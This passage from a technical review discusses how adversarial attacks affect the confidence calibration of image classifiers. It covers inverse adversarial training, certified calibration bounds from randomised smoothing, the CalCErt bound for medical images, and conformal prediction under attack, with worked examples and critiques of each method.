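Compression scaling can't separate right labels from wrong ones, so it raises the confidence of wrong labels too. Suppose an attack leaves 88 right labels with a confidence of 0.5 and 12 wrong ones with a confidence of 1.0. The ECE is 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 1.0 = 0.56. If compression scaling raises 0.5 to 0.90 and leaves 1.0 unchanged, the ECE falls to 0.088 + 0.12 ≈ 0.21, close to the 0.218 measured on the ResNet-50. But every wrong label still has a higher confidence than every right one, so a threshold of 0.95 would accept only wrong labels.

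On clean images, too, a wrong label that used to get a confidence of 0.5, and so was checked by a person, may now get 0.90 and pass a threshold of 0.8. Resetting the threshold by the 99% rule prevents this but also removes any benefit. As long as scaling preserves the order of confidences, the new threshold accepts exactly the same images as the old one, and the thresholded robust error doesn't change. Compression scaling can therefore help a user who reads confidence as a probability, if most labels are right, but not one who uses it to decide when to abstain.

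### Training the network to stay confident

A network that has learned low confidence on altered images is an easy target for someone who wants it to abstain. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, train for the opposite behaviour. Their inverse adversarial attack looks for a small change that leaves the network with the correct label but little confidence in it. It minimises

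−ln p_y − (w/K) × Σₖ ln pₖ

The first term favours the correct class y, and the second favours equal probabilities for all K classes. Setting the derivative with respect to each logit to zero gives the probability of the correct class at the minimum:

p_y = (1 + w/K) / (1 + w)

With w = 5 and ten classes, p_y is 0.25 and each wrong class gets 0.083. A larger w would bring the confidence closer to its lowest possible value of 0.1, but it would shrink the correct class's lead, so an imperfect search would flip more labels.

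On an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the attack left accuracy about 0.69 above mean confidence, roughly as expected if most images ended with confidence near 0.25. The attack needs access to the network's weights, since images made on one network hardly lowered the confidence of another.

Inverse adversarial training adds images made by the inverse attack to the training set, with their correct labels at full confidence. Cheng and colleagues report that this method gave the best resistance to their attack. Combining it with ordinary adversarial training preserved robustness to label flips and reduced the drop in confidence. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training made a network more sensitive to the inverse attack than normal training did.

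This evidence is preliminary. The preprint is visibly unfinished, with two comparison tables that contain no numbers, and it reports no thresholded robust errors. There is still a real disagreement over what to train the network to do, and the better target depends on how serious the consequences of abstaining are.

### Proven bounds from random noise

If a classifier has only been shown to withstand particular attacks, a stronger attack may still succeed. A certified bound avoids this problem because it holds for every change to the image within a stated distance. Emde and colleagues extend such bounds from predicted labels to calibration.

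They start with randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into one with provable properties. The program adds random Gaussian noise of strength σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label wins a share p_A of the copies and the runner-up wins p_B, the label cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.32. The proof works because a small shift of the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote can't change abruptly.

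The same reasoning limits the confidence, which is now the average of the softmax outputs over the noisy copies. If the confidence on the original image is z, then after any change of length R or less it lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ)

For z = 0.9, R = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, the limits are 0.81 and 0.95. More noise narrows the range but makes the images harder to classify. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed for sampling error, so that each label guarantee holds with at least 99.9% probability.

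### The worst possible Brier score

Once the label of every image is certain to stay the same, the worst Brier score is easy to find. The attacker lowers the confidence of each right label to its lower limit l and raises that of each wrong label to its upper limit u. For N images, the result is

(1/N) × [ Σ over right labels of (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong labels of u² ]

Here is an example with three images, again with R = 0.1 and σ = 0.25:

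| Image | Label | Confidence | Lower limit | Upper limit | Worst squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 2 | Right | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The Brier score is 0.18 before the attack and can't exceed 0.27 after it. Emde and colleagues found that a radius of 0.25 roughly doubled the Brier score of networks with little smoothing but raised it by less than 50% for more heavily smoothed networks.

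### Why the worst calibration error is harder to find

The extreme confidences that maximise the Brier score do not necessarily maximise the ECE, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Suppose the ECE uses three equal-width bins, so the top bin starts at 2/3. Before the attack, all three images fall in the top bin and the ECE is 0.13. At the extremes that maximise the Brier score, the confidences are 0.81, 0.67 and 0.82, so all three images stay in the top bin, but the ECE falls to 0.10.

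An attacker can get a higher ECE by instead lowering the confidence of the wrong label to just under 2/3. The image then moves to the middle bin, where no correct prediction offsets the error, and the ECE rises to about 0.40. Finding the worst case therefore requires choosing a bin for each image as well as a confidence.

Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

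maximise (1/N) × Σₘ | Σₙ aₙₘ × (cₙ − zₙₘ) |

Here aₙₘ is 1 if image n goes into bin m and 0 otherwise, cₙ is 1 if the classifier labels image n correctly and 0 otherwise, and zₙₘ is the confidence that image n would have in bin m. Each image must go into exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both the bin's limits and the image's certified limits. With 7,000 images and 15 bins, there are 105,000 values of aₙₘ to choose.

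Emde and colleagues' solver temporarily lets the aₙₘ take values between 0 and 1, then gradually forces each one to 0 or 1. It handled 7,000 images in under two minutes and found errors up to about 0.2 higher than simple gradient ascent did. But it may stop short of the true maximum, so the result is not a proven upper bound, and they call it an approximate certified calibration error.

A tester who needs a proven upper bound can get a loose one by averaging the largest possible gap for each image, because binning can cancel gaps but not increase them. For the three images above, this gives (0.19 + 0.33 + 0.82)/3, or about 0.45, while the true maximum is about 0.40.

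### Training for a better bound

Adversarial calibration training tries to lower these worst-case values. At each step, the program searches for changes that make either the Brier score or the approximate calibration error of the batch as high as possible. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the ordinary loss on the changed images. Emde and colleagues applied this for ten passes through the data to smoothed networks that had already undergone adversarial training. The table gives the approximate certified calibration error in per cent on CIFAR-10:

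| ℓ2 radius | Share of images certifiably correct | Adversarial training only | Training on Brier attacks | Training on calibration-error attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8 | 27.1 | 27.2 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3 | 41.3 | 42.2 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4 | 52.1 | 47.1 |

The improvement is clear only at the two larger radii, where the error remains so high that a user could hardly rely on the confidence. On ImageNet, the gain was only 1% to 2%. The new methods also had more chances to do well, because Emde and colleagues fine-tuned 16 versions of each starting network per method and the table shows the best results. However, they report that further ordinary adversarial training could not match the new methods.

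### CalCErt and medical images

Randomised smoothing is expensive because every prediction needs thousands of noisy copies. *CalCErt* proposes a cheaper bound for medical image classifiers that needs no smoothing or retraining. It covers ℓ2 changes of up to R and treats each confidence bin separately:

gap under attack ≤ gap on clean images + √( ln(2/0.05) / (2m) ) + L × R

m is the number of images in the bin, and the square root allows for chance variation in the measured accuracy. L is the steepest slope of the confidence at any of those images, so L × R estimates how far an attack can move the confidence. If the clean gap is 0.04, m is 200, L is 1.5 and R is 0.1, the bound is 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.29. The method leaves out images so close to the edge of a bin that the attack might move them into the next bin.

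Across eight medical image collections and three sizes of vision transformer, the new bound held in 90% to 99% of bins, depending on the attack. Bounds taken from the calibration error on perturbed validation images held in fewer than half of the bins. The new bound failed much more often on three collections of organ scans whose test images differ from the validation images. It was also loose, and typically differed from the measured gap by 0.3 to 0.5.

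The bound in *CalCErt* is better understood as an estimate than as a certificate, because it fails in up to a tenth of bins on familiar data. One reason is that the method measures the confidence's slope only at the original image, although the confidence may fall more steeply nearby. A saturated softmax is an extreme case, since its slope is almost zero. The bound's second term also covers only chance variation in accuracy, not the drop when an attack flips labels. *CalCErt* acknowledges that it does not guarantee accuracy under attack and describes its work as exploratory.

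### Changes outside the bounds

Even a correct certificate covers only a specified set of image changes. The results of Emde and colleagues apply to ℓ2 changes within a radius R, and only to images whose labels are certified at that radius. The calculation excludes all other images, although an attacker may choose one of them.

The radii are also small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budgets. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, well beyond the largest radius in the table above. A radius of 1.0 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 4.6/255. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, it covers changes only up to 0.66/255, less than one step of an 8-bit value.

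Rotating a picture or covering part of it with a sticker usually changes it by much more than any of these radii in ℓ2 distance, even if people still recognise the object at once. A bound around a photograph of a bird does not cover images of noise, which lie far from every photograph. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so it does not hold if the user runs the original network without the added noise.

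### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction replaces the single label and its confidence with a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the user sets aside n labelled images for calibration and proceeds as follows:

1. For each calibration image, compute the score 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
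2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let Q be the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new image, return every class with a probability of at least 1 − Q.

With 99 calibration images, Q is the 90th score. If Q is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph with probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for fox gets the set {cat, dog}. The guarantee doesn't assume the network is good, but the new images must come from the same source as the calibration images. It also holds on average over images, not for each one.

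An attack breaks the assumption about the source. If a small change to the cat photograph produces probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the set becomes {dog}. This smaller set looks more certain, but it no longer contains the correct label. A tester should therefore report the average set size together with the coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the correct label. The share of attacked images that get a single wrong label is also useful because it corresponds most closely to confident mistakes.

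*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studies what happens if the user attacks the calibration images too. The attack lowers the probability of the correct class on those images, which raises Q and lets more classes into each set. Coverage therefore rises as the calibration attack gets stronger and falls as the attack on the test images gets stronger. If the two attacks are the same, the calibration and test images again come from the same source, so the guarantee holds again.

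A user rarely knows how strong an attack will be, so Qian and Xing looked for ranges of attack strength at test time over which coverage stays between 88% and 92%. Their theory implies that a stronger attack during calibration moves this range towards stronger test attacks without widening it, but in their experiments with vision transformers the range also widened. Outside the range, coverage can be too low, or it can be too high, which makes the prediction sets larger than necessary and less informative.

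They also found that adversarial training made the sets substantially smaller on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and TinyImageNet. Their theoretical explanation assumes that the network spreads the remaining probability evenly over all the wrong classes. This assumption fits confident mistakes poorly, because in those one wrong class gets nearly all of that probability.

The study's main weakness is that it tests only one-step attacks, made with the fast gradient sign method. Calibrating on these attacks at 8/255 does not guarantee coverage against projected gradient descent of the same size. Qian and Xing also tried an earlier conformal method that uses randomised smoothing, and it failed to maintain coverage on CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. That method's guarantee is for ℓ2 changes, and the failure may reflect how far such an ℓ∞ attack can move an image in ℓ2 distance.
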